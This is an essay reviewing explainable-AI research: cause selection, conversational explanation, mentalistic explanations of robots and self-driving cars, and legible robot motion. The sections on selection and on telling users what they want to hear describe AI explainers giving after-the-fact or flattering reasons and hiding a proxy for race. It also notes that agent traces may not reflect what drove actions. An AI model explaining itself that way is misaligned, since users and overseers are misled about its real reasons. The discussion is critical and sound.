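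The other claim is that the most probable explanation is not always the best one. We can be certain there was oxygen around Challenger and less certain that the seal failed, but the failed seal is the better explanation because everybody already knows about the oxygen.

Both claims are compatible with people using probabilities. Lombrozo's participants used them, especially when she stated them plainly, and when two single diseases explained the symptoms equally well, 92 per cent chose the more common one. A confidence figure of 70 per cent doesn't explain a diagnosis, but a doctor may need it to decide whether to order another test, so the claims don't show that an AI system should hide how confident it is.

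### Selecting causes for a user

In 2018 Miller knew of no research that used these human habits to select causes for AI explanations. Lai, Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt in *Selective Explanations* (2023). They suggested three goals for selection: relevance, abnormality and changeability. They tested only relevance, using the task of judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model judged each review, and LIME, the feature-attribution tool, highlighted the ten words that had contributed most to its judgement. People marked the words they considered relevant in ten sample reviews. A second, much simpler model learned from these marks to predict which words people would consider relevant in new reviews, and the display greyed out the rest.

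The first study had 118 participants. Those who saw selective explanations had marked the words themselves. They felt they understood the AI better and found it more useful, but they also found the work more mentally demanding. Selective explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance.

The second study, with 161 participants, based its selective explanations on pooled marks from people in the first study. With randomly chosen reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6 to 81.8 per cent and reduced overreliance from 44.4 to 31.5 per cent. Going by these figures, people accepted the AI's correct judgements about as often as before (roughly 95 per cent, compared with 94), so they did not simply become more suspicious of it. But when the researchers reused the 20 reviews from the first study, the improvement disappeared. The AI was also wrong on half the reviews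 by design, so the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller with a system that was usually right.

More recent work uses language models to select causes. In *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), they explained predictions about students' performance using theories from the social sciences, including the abnormal conditions model. Explanations based on that theory passed nearly nine in ten of the checks on whether the language models had followed it. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) includes instructions of this kind, which tell the language model to prefer causes that are abnormal, recent and under the student's control, and then to select one explanation that meets all three criteria. In the loan example no factor meets all three, so a language model with these instructions would have to compromise, and the applicant would not know how it had done so.

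Tailoring explanations to a type of reader has had mixed results. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used language models to explain task plans to different readers, such as AI experts and non-experts, and asked people which reader each explanation was for. People answered correctly 49.8 per cent of the time for construction plans and 62.4 per cent for agriculture plans. These figures measure how well people recognised the tailoring, not whether it helped the intended reader.

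### When selection leaves out the cause that matters

The main danger is that the explanation omits the important cause. Lai and colleagues' system greyed out words such as "this" and "movie", which don't indicate whether a review is positive. If the AI relied on such words, users would have reason to distrust its judgement, and an explanation that hid them would make the AI look more sensible than it was. A loan program might likewise use applicants' postcodes as a stand-in for race. If users didn't think postcodes were relevant, a system that selected causes by relevance would leave them out of its explanation.

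This is why Lai and colleagues greyed the words out instead of deleting them. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest keeping the whole original explanation and highlighting parts of it. They also recommend choosing the selection goal to fit the purpose. An engineer looking for errors needs the abnormal causes, a rejected applicant needs the changeable ones, and an auditor looking for bias needs any that relate to race or gender.

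Giving users everything and letting them choose also has problems. Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested explanations of song recommendations and found that the most complete and accurate ones gave people the best understanding, but took more effort than people thought worthwhile. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that users may skip the information they need. Someone planning their finances with an AI assistant might avoid a section on "limitations" because it would make them anxious, or ignore explanations altogether because the assistant is usually right.

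Another remedy is to tell users what an explanation does not cover. In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw three explanations of an AI's score for an applicant, Alex. The researchers then asked them to predict a second applicant's score from those explanations alone, to see whether they realised that the explanations applied only to Alex. Participants could also question a conversational system, which gave further explanations but didn't point out when the earlier ones didn't support their conclusions. The paper proposes a system that does point this out and guides users to an explanation that can answer their question.

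## What makes explaining a conversation?

Which cause to mention also depends on what the listener already knows. In *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993) gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George, and others believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite a cause they thought would be news to the partner, and they changed their explanations for partners who knew different things.

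Denis Hilton's 1990 conversational model requires every explanation to give a true cause that also suits the question and the listener's knowledge. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) splits explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out what most probably caused the event, then "tunes" the result to the listener. In the Challenger disaster, for example, cold weather stiffened the rubber seals of a booster rocket. An explainer should mention the seals to someone asking about the shuttle's design, and the weather to someone asking about the decision to launch. Both answers are true and come from the same account of the accident.

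Hilton also showed that people judge whether an explanation is true separately from whether it is informative and relevant. In one experiment, participants read about a factory worker with lung cancer who was suing his employer because cancer was nine times as common there as in comparable industries. When they learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, they became less inclined to believe that the factory had caused his illness. In another case, participants read that a watch broke when a hammer hit it. After learning that the blow was a routine factory test, they still believed that it had broken the watch, but they found it a less informative and less relevant explanation, presumably because other watches survive the test. Checking a machine's explanations for accuracy would catch false explanations but miss true ones that are uninformative or irrelevant.

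### Four ways to answer badly

Hilton took his standard for a good answer from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to follow four maxims. A machine can break any of them. Take the loan applicant whom the bank's program refused because she had 60 penalty points and the limit was 40. Suppose the bank lent to her last year, when she had 35 points. Since then she has run up a card balance, moved to a temporary contract and started receiving her salary in a foreign currency. She asks why the bank refused her this time.

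| Maxim | What it requires | An answer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "Your rent is too high." The program ignores rent, but a language model wrote the answer and the reason sounded likely. |
| Quantity | Give enough information, but no more than that | "You did not meet our criteria" is too little. A list of everything the program checked, including what added no points, is too much. |
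| Relation | Be relevant | "Your income is low." This is true, but her income was just as low last year. |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "INC_BAND_3: +25; CCB_UTIL: +10." |

Too much information can mislead readers as well as waste their time. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of David, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme, so people expected better grades if he studied 3 hours and worse grades if he studied 31. In a later study, Tetlock told participants that he had picked the details at random, and the effect disappeared. People had apparently assumed that nobody would mention the details unless they mattered. Users who see a chart of thirty factors may well assume that all thirty matter.

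The maxims can also conflict. Hilton followed the *New York Times* coverage of the Challenger disaster, which at first vaguely blamed something about the booster rocket and then became more and more specific. Each step made the explanation more useful but also more likely to be wrong. The same trade-off between usefulness and accuracy applies when a program explains something whose cause is uncertain.

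A listener can hear a true cause and still come away with a false explanation. One early theory was that ice blown loose at lift-off had punctured the shuttle's skin. Someone who heard "cold weather" and thought of the ice would have misunderstood how the cold caused the accident. Likewise, the loan applicant might hear "foreign currency" and conclude that the bank distrusts foreign employers, when the points were for exchange-rate risk. The bank would not learn of the misunderstanding unless she said something more.

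### Finding out whether the listener has understood

*A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding between two parties in a dialogue. In Walton's example, Arlene explains the office photocopier to Bob, who has used other photocopiers. She can work out which features of this machine he won't know, so she explains those rather than photocopying in general, and he can ask about anything she misses. An expert system that only replays its inferences, as MYCIN did, needs no knowledge of the user. A "deep explanation" requires the system to estimate what the user does and doesn't know, and Walton thought this kind came closest to the purpose of an explanation.

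Walton also warned that people can feel sure they understand something when they don't, so in 2011 he added a closing stage in which the explainer may test the explainee. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued that repeating an explanation proves little, and that someone who understands it can answer new questions. Bob would pass if he could work out a copying job that Arlene had not explained. Walton also allowed the parties to stop for practical reasons, since a persistent questioner could otherwise keep the dialogue going forever.

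Before answering a "why?" question, an explainer has to know what the person wants. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, point out that the person may want an explanation of something both parties accept, or an argument that a doubtful claim is true. Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, argue that doctors who question a diagnostic program typically want the argument. In their example, a 32-year-old woman has dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough, and the program diagnoses a form of anaemia. The doctor asks why it isn't leukaemia, and the program replies that leukaemia would not account for two of the laboratory findings. They think the doctor wants reasons to believe this diagnosis and has little use for the ability to reason about imaginary patients.

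This is a fair objection to treating every "why?" as a request for understanding. But Bodlović and colleagues grant that some questions about imaginary patients matter, such as whether the diagnosis would change if the woman had no fever. A doctor who can't answer that will struggle to judge whether the program gave the fever the right weight. So Walton's examination still seems useful, as long as the questions are relevant to the doctor's actual patient.

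### When nobody knows yet what needs explaining

In Walton's dialogues, the explainee arrives with a gap in understanding and the explainer fills it. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (*Explanation as a Social Practice*, 2020) argue that the two parties often have to discover the gap together. In their example, an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of further training to a job-seeker. She might want a justification so she can challenge the recommendation, or she might want to know what to do next. Her questions change as she learns more about the field.

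The explainer adapts to the explainee by monitoring, which means watching for signs of what the explainee has understood, and by scaffolding, which means giving just enough help for the next step and withdrawing it later. Rohlfing and colleagues describe this process with three quantities that change over time. C is the explainee's actual understanding, which the explainer cannot observe. M is the explainer's estimate of C, based on the explainee's questions and reactions. G is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand. The difference between M and G determines what the explainer does next. The explainee also shapes the explanation, because every question or puzzled look changes M and may change G.

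In one experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. However, their task was not explaining, and Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about which kinds of scaffolding help in explanatory dialogues. A chat program also has less information about its listener than a person in the same room would. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users check language models' answers in real conversations, the record shows what users write next but little of what they privately believe or decide.

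### Programs that keep track of the listener

To explain in this way, a program needs a model of its listener, a way to handle follow-up questions and repair misunderstandings, and a memory of what it has already explained. Researchers built such programs long before language models. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, from the early 1990s, kept a record of what the user knew and how expert they were. It updated the record by asking the user directly and by making inferences from their requests for clarification. It handled interruptions in sub-dialogues. Cawsey tried it on only a few people and did not compare it with anything else. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris built an advisory system that represented the effect each statement was meant to have on the listener, which helped it recover when the listener did not understand.

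*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues) proposes a memory for household robots that know the same user for years. In its example, a robot has put a birthday cake out on the patio, and its owner asks why. "To keep it cool" is true, but she already knows that cakes like this one need to stay cool. She may not realise that the cake is too big for the fridge or know how cold it is outside, or she may think that a cake doesn't belong on a patio. The robot would look through its earlier exchanges with her, leave out the facts and rules she probably knows, and mention the rest. This "uncommon ground" is the opposite of the common ground that people share when they work together. The proposed design is for robots that reason with explicit facts and rules, and it depends on the robot guessing correctly what the user knows.

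Language models make it easy to ask follow-up questions, but a model that has the conversation's history may not use it well. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes an imaginary case, based on research on AI tutors, in which a student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times and the tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. She is misreading which term to isolate, and a human tutor would probably have asked her what she was trying to do.

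### Does conversation beat a static display?

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, using eleven facts about the applicant, and could change their decision after seeing the AI's advice. Some had a dashboard of explanations, while others had a chat in which they picked questions, such as which facts mattered most or what minimum change would reverse the prediction. In another version, a language model ran the chat and users could type freely.

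The chat brought limited improvements in understanding and trust over the dashboard. Both led to clear overreliance, and the language model made it worse. He and colleagues suspect that exploring the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the system, in which case the extra trust was hardly an advantage.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat to fixed written guidance. The 42 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. It made mistakes such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everybody saw the model's predictions and charts of how each factor affected them. One group could also ask a language model questions, while the other could read a set of questions and answers. They practised on sixteen cases,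 half of which the model got badly wrong, and then made new predictions without the chat or the written answers.

Participants' predictions were off by 99 bikes on average, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered about 48 per cent of questions about how the model worked (guessing would have scored 20 per cent) and about 33 per cent of questions about where it went wrong (17 per cent for guessing). The two groups did not differ on any of these measures, and neither used its assistance much. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. It also had no group without assistance, so people may have beaten the model mostly because they already knew that cyclists dislike wind.

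Comparisons of this kind are scarce, according to a review cited in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026). The same paper describes a study in which 30 healthcare professionals reported that conversation helped them understand a model's assessments. In another, 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations in clinician-friendly formats higher for trust and usability than raw feature-attribution charts. This suggests some of chat's appeal may come from plain wording, which a static display can also offer.

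Experiments that measured performance, rather than asking people what they thought, have so far given little support to the claim that dialogue beats a good static display. But they tested only part of the theory. They gave users an assistant to question, while the explainer described by Walton and by Rohlfing and colleagues also checks whether the explainee has understood. In Kruschel and colleagues' experiment, people asked for little help, which limited what an assistant that waits for questions could do for them.

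### Telling users what they want to hear

An explainer that adapts to its listener may adapt too much. Mathur and Desai imagine David, who tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, has a small budget and is travelling with a child. When he asks why it recommended a destination, it replies that it put family-friendly parks first because he has a child with him and likes the outdoors. This satisfies David, but the assistant may have assembled the reason from what he had told it after making the recommendation, and he has no way to know.

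In Hilton's model, the explainer finds the causes first and then fits the explanation to the listener. The explainer may choose among those causes and put them in suitable words, but may not add new ones. Designers can apply this rule by making the language model take its facts from the system it is explaining, as Kruschel and colleagues did. In David's case, a developer could rerun the request without the child and see whether the recommendation changed. Fitting an explanation to what people know may also be a different skill from pleasing them. Slugoski and colleagues found that people who habitually adjust their behaviour to their company were no more likely than others to tailor explanations to the listener's knowledge, and possibly less likely.

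This rule doesn't remove all the risk. The language model in He and colleagues' experiment also worked from the output of explanation tools, and it still increased overreliance. Tuning can also mislead by omission. Cold weather is the right answer to why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on earlier ones, but that answer leaves out the seals, which, as Hilton noted, still need redesigning. Letting users inspect the evidence may help, although *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments with mixed results. Access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they barely support the claim.

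Walton's examination is a stronger safeguard, because it measures what users can do after an explanation instead of how much they liked it. Kruschel and colleagues used a version of it when they took the assistant away before the final predictions. A developer could test an explainer this way before release, even if few users would accept an exam after every answer.

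## Do people explain machines as they explain persons?

Causes are enough to explain why a barn burned down or a shuttle exploded. But when people ask why somebody did something, they usually also want to know what that person was trying to achieve. The psychologist Bertram Malle built a theory of everyday explanation around this difference, and researchers have since applied it to robots.

### Why Ines cycled to work

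On Malle's theory, the explainer first judges whether the behaviour was intentional. People agree about this quite consistently, according to *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024). They explain unintentional behaviour by its causes. For intentional behaviour they can cite reasons, the history behind those reasons, or enabling factors. Suppose Ines, who normally takes the train, cycles to work one morning. Her colleagues could explain it in several ways:

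- She thought the trains were on strike (a belief).
- She wanted to be at her desk by nine (a desire).
- She prefers the ride along the river to a crowded train (a valuing).
- She grew up in a town where everybody cycled (the history of her reasons).
- A friend had repaired her bicycle (an enabling factor).

The belief, the desire and the valuing are reason explanations, because they cite what Ines had in mind when she decided. Her childhood may be why she enjoys cycling, but she need not have thought about it that morning. The repair explains how she was able to cycle, given that she wanted to. If she skidded on wet leaves and fell off, the leaves would be a cause, since she didn't fall for a reason.

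The explainer can also give a person's reason without mentioning that the person believed it. "Because the trains were on strike" gives the same reason as "because she thought the trains were on strike", but if there was no strike, only the second is true. Likewise, if a robot stops for a pedestrian who isn't there, the explanation has to say that the robot thought there was one.

Malle's theory describes how people explain behaviour and leaves open what causes it. Psychologists in this field accept that beliefs and desires may not be the causes even of human behaviour, as *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* notes. People still use them to understand and predict each other.

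### Purposes without minds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the same strategy works for some machines. To predict a chess computer's next move, we can assume that it wants to win and knows the position, and work out what a rational player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We could also take the design stance and predict the move from what the program is supposed to do, or the physical stance and predict it from the state of the circuits, but neither is much use to somebody playing against the computer. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, quotes Dennett's remark that a system counts as intentional if we can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them.

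A teleological explanation cites a purpose, goal or function, while a mechanistic explanation cites the parts and processes that led to the result. Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, uses the example of a tyre. We can explain its round shape mechanistically, by how the factory made it, or teleologically, by the fact that round tyres roll efficiently.

Adults are more selective than children about teleological explanations, which explain a thing by its purpose. Lombrozo reports in *The structure and function of explanations* that children will claim that mountains are for climbing, while adults generally accept purposes only for artefacts, their parts and biological traits. She and Susan Carey found that adults accept a function as an explanation only if it helped to bring about the thing being explained. For example, they accept that tigers have stripes for camouflage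 because camouflage is part of the reason striped tigers exist today, whereas climbers had nothing to do with the existence of mountains. Adults become less strict when they have to answer quickly. Lombrozo also points out that most people who accept the camouflage explanation know almost nothing about how natural selection works.

By this standard, "it stopped to let the pedestrians cross" can be a true explanation of what a self-driving car did, even if the car has no mind. It is true if engineers designed or trained the car to stop for pedestrians and it stopped for that reason, but false if a faulty sensor stopped the car just as the pedestrians arrived. A passenger might easily accept the explanation in both cases, because a purpose can satisfy people who know nothing about the mechanism.

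### Robots and self-driving cars

In 2019 Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people interact with robots, and Malle used his theory to analyse how people explain robots' behaviour in their own words. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf cite that study as evidence that people spontaneously use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans. Datteri notes that the study was not designed to determine whether people thought the robots' mental states were real.

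People seem to leave some parts of the human mind out when they explain machines. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations that people expected from robots cited what the robot perceived, wanted or thought. Very few cited a feeling or a choice, and only two explicitly mentioned something else the robot could have done. This fits earlier findings that people credit robots with some ability to act and think, but much less ability to feel.

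Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied self-driving cars. They made 14 short animations of traffic viewed from above. In one, a blue car slows down at a corner where a building blocks the view, turns right and stops for pedestrians. Each of 54 participants watched seven animations, knowing the blue car's destination, and responded to four prompts about each:

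- describe what the car did
- explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (the teleological prompt)
- explain how the scenario influenced it (the mechanistic prompt)
- describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently (the counterfactual prompt)

Even the descriptions often mentioned purposes. The researchers found phrases such as "in order to" and "to let" in 38 per cent of them.

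Another 382 people then rated the 986 responses to the other three prompts. Each response's quality score was the average of its ratings for how detailed, complete and satisfying it was. Responses to the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored higher than those to the counterfactual prompt, but the effects were small. The regression coefficients were 0.09 for the teleological prompt (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13) and 0.10 for the mechanistic prompt (0.05 to 0.14). For trust, both coefficients were only 0.04, and the interval for the teleological prompt included zero.

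Asking for purposes produced no better explanations than asking for mechanisms. For the blind corner, an explanation that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, and one that the pedestrians and the sharp turn had made it slow down scored 4.78. People mixed the two, and 73 per cent of the responses contained at least two kinds of explanation. However, the raters also judged how much each response was about the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted quality and trust better than anything else they judged, whichever prompt the writer had answered.

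The design may have favoured explanations that cite a purpose. Unlike the writers, the raters did not know where the car was going, so a response that mentioned its goal could tell them something new. The counterfactual prompt was also the only one of the three that didn't ask for an explanation. One low-scoring response to it was that the car could have kept going and maybe hit the people.

Counterfactual explanations have done better elsewhere. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne found that people preferred them to mechanistic ones for a program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a complex system such as a car as an agent, and so want to know its goals, but don't see a program that applies a simple rule that way. This is plausible, but their experiment had no simple system for comparison.

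Half of the writers had read about a "self-driving car" and the other half just about a "car". Their explanations did not differ significantly in quality or in how much they were about goals. For both measures, the data were about 50 times as likely if the label made no difference as if it did. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have no qualms about ascribing beliefs and desires to self-driving cars. The results are good evidence about how people write explanations, but weaker evidence about which explanations they accept, because the questions about quality always called the vehicle a self-driving car. Nobody was asked to rate an explanation of a human driver's behavior.

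### Should a machine give reasons?

Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots should give reasons for their intentional actions, in terms of beliefs and desires, because people already interpret behaviour that way. Knowing a robot's purpose should also help people predict what it will do. A passenger who knows that a self-driving car is heading for the station can predict that it will find another route if a road is closed, which she could not predict just from knowing how it steered round the last corner.

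The main objection is that such language credits machines with minds they may not have. It could also help their makers avoid blame. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after a crash, a company could draw attention away from the designers by describing what the car did as if a person had done it. Even a harmless sentence such as "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may lead users to think of the car as more human than it is. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, accepts that artificial agents lack genuine mental states but considers it ethical to attribute intentions to them, as long as it is clear that they are artificial.

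People can credit a robot with too much. In an experiment that Thellman and de Graaf describe, 155 people watched a video in which a human distracted a robot called Pepper and moved a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it, though robots of this kind arguably have no beliefs about what other people think. The mistake also seemed to affect how people dealt with Pepper, since those who made it were less willing to accept the robot's unfair offers in a negotiation task. Unlike the objectors, Thellman and de Graaf conclude that robots may have to explain themselves so that people attribute the right beliefs to them.

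It is also unclear how literally people mean what they say about machines. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people ascribed beliefs and desires to geometrical shapes moving on a screen, and researchers often assume that they didn't believe the shapes had minds. Datteri argues that anyone who genuinely attributes a belief to a robot is committed to that belief being real in some sense. But people can also accept an idea for the sake of argument without believing it, and he warns researchers against inferring what people attribute to robots too directly from their words or questionnaire answers. So a participant who wrote that the car "wanted" to turn may have meant it literally or as shorthand.

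Whether people think a robot's mental states are real may not affect how well they predict its behaviour. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, whom Datteri quotes, know of no evidence that it does. It could still matter for blame, since it makes little sense to blame a car for a decision if "decision" was only shorthand.

### Do reasons help people predict?

There is good evidence that people use reasons to explain machines, but much less evidence that reasons help people predict what machines will do. Gyevnar and colleagues measured only what people thought of the explanations, so their study doesn't show whether purposes help people predict a car's behaviour.

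People can go wrong when they predict an action from a belief, even in a simple case. In the "Sally-Anne" task, a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to understand that Sally now has a false belief. Adults normally pass easily, but *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) found that some get it wrong when a robot takes Sally's place. They may have been unsure what a robot can perceive or know. Datteri (2026) adds that people who ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot may not assume that it will act on them rationally. For example, a pedestrian might think a car "wants" to avoid hurting her and still not count on it to brake.

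To test whether an explanation's wording matters, researchers need to vary the wording while keeping the machine's behaviour the same. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk Psychological Attribution* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for this. It shows people a simulated robot and uses a language model to explain the robot's behaviour in mentalistic, teleological or mechanistic terms. The platform separates purposes from mental states, which Gyevnar and colleagues combined in a single rating. For example, "It turned left to reach the charger" gives a purpose without implying that the robot wanted anything.

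A purpose can also belong to the people behind the system. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a rejected loan applicant may reasonably expect an explanation that covers the bank's financial goals as well as the factors in its model. The bank could tell her that it refuses risky applicants to avoid losses. This explanation doesn't attribute a goal to the program, but she would still need to know what made her application risky.

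### When the machine gets it wrong

The other objection to explaining machines by reasons is that reasons hide the mechanism, which matters most when a machine fails. Malle's theory partly answers this, because people expect causes for unintended behaviour. For this reason, Thellman and de Graaf want robots to distinguish their intentional actions from accidents. For example, a robot that drops a cup should say that its gripper slipped.

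Mistakes are harder to explain than accidents. A self-driving car might brake hard because its software has classified a plastic bag as a pedestrian. Saying "It braked to protect a pedestrian" hides the mistake. A passenger who is told "It took a plastic bag for a pedestrian" learns that the car can confuse the two. This belief explanation may be more useful to her than a description of the image classifier. But to predict when the car is likely to make the same mistake again, she needs to know something about the mechanism, for instance that the camera performs badly in low sun. Dennett also thought that we generally turn to the physical stance when something breaks down.

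A reason explanation also requires something in the machine that the reason describes. Winikoff's coffee robot kept explicit records of its beliefs and goals, so a program could read its reasons from them. A neural network usually has no such records, so a designer who wants it to give reasons has to infer them from its behaviour or internal workings, and may infer the wrong ones. A language-model agent's trace may contain many phrases like "I want to" and "I think", but it can't replace such records because it may not accurately reflect what produced the agent's actions.

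## Can behaviour explain itself?

People can often work out a purpose from behaviour alone. Someone who sees a neighbour take out a key at her front door doesn't need to ask why. Roboticists have tried to design movements that make a robot's purpose easier to work out. If they succeed, a machine can show its goal before anybody asks, without giving verbal reasons that may be false.

People start inferring purposes from behaviour before they can talk. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, repeatedly showed infants an animation of a circle that jumped over a rectangle to reach another circle. Then they removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, even though the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect,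 so the needless jump apparently surprised them. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports similar evidence from nine-month-olds.

Gergely and Csibra explained these results by the principle of rational action, which *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) defines as the assumption that actions bring about goals by the most efficient means available. The principle connects an action, a goal and a situation, so anyone who knows two of them can work out the third. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003) found in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* that twelve-month-olds could infer a goal or an obstacle that was out of sight. For example, if a screen hid the spot a figure had jumped over, the infants expected an obstacle behind it. The ability seems to develop between nine and twelve months. Wagner and Carey (2005), in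 *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, supported the finding about unseen goals in a similar experiment with extra controls.

Looking times can't show whether infants think the circle wants anything. The 1995 paper credited them with Dennett's intentional stance, but the later papers replaced this with the simpler claim that one-year-olds need to think only of a purpose. An infant who does so can understand that the chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side", but not that "it wanted to be on the other side".

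### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into mathematics. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions to take. An observer sees the actions and has to work backwards to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal, given the actions the observer has seen. It is proportional to the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal, multiplied by the prior, which is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. To calculate the probability of the actions, Baker and colleagues assumed that every step takes effort until the agent reaches its goal, and that the agent usually takes the route requiring the least effort but sometimes strays from it.

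In the test, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused along the way so that they could rate how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and in others the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round a solid wall, people thought A and B about equally likely. When it made the same movement round a wall with a gap, they thought B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

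In a second experiment, people judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point on its path. In a third, they saw where the dot had gone before and predicted its route from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule of thumb, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlations with people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

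| Assumption about the dot | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may make a stop before its final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version of inverse planning fits very well in each experiment, though which version is best varies. The rule of thumb does nearly as well in the first experiment, because most paths point fairly directly at their goal. The two differ mainly when the latest step fits two goals but the earlier path favours one. For instance, when the dot had gone round the wall despite the gap and its latest step fitted both A and B, people thought A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb makes them about equal. So people take the whole path into account.

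The task was also much easier than interpreting behaviour usually is. Participants were told that they were watching an intelligent alien. They could see the whole maze, and in the first two experiments letters marked the possible goals.

### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, used the same mathematics to choose a robot's movements. They distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the distinction to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result, but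 nobody expects such careful writing in a private diary.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand close together, A on the right and B on the left. For each cup, an observer can add the effort of the movement so far to the least effort needed to finish the reach, then subtract the least effort needed to reach that cup from the start. The result is the extra effort the movement involves if that cup is the goal. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the probability that a cup is the goal is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by e^(−extra effort), so a cup becomes less likely as its extra effort grows.

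Say the hand begins by swinging out to the right. This adds 0.2 to the best cost of reaching A and 1.5 to the best cost of reaching B. If both cups were equally likely beforehand, then

P(A) = e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + e^(−1.5)) = 0.819 / (0.819 + 0.223) ≈ 0.79

If the hand had moved straight towards A instead, it would have added nothing to the effort of reaching A and, because the cups are so close together, only 0.3 to the effort of reaching B. The probability of A would then be 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.57. The observer learns very little from this movement because it is nearly as efficient for reaching B. By moving slightly less efficiently, the robot makes B a much worse explanation of what it is doing.

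The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal, G*, along the way, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the weight, for example the time remaining. Suppose the observer gives A probabilities of 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98 after three stages of the swinging reach, and 0.57, 0.70 and 0.95 after the same stages of the direct one. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the swinging reach scores 0.86 and the direct reach 0.68. Yet the direct reach is more predictable, because someone who already knew the robot was reaching for A would expect it to go straight there.

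The two properties don't always conflict. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups, the direct path is also the most legible, since leaning to either side would suggest one of the other cups.

### What people made of it

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The researchers combined speed and accuracy into a score, which averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two kinds of movement was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

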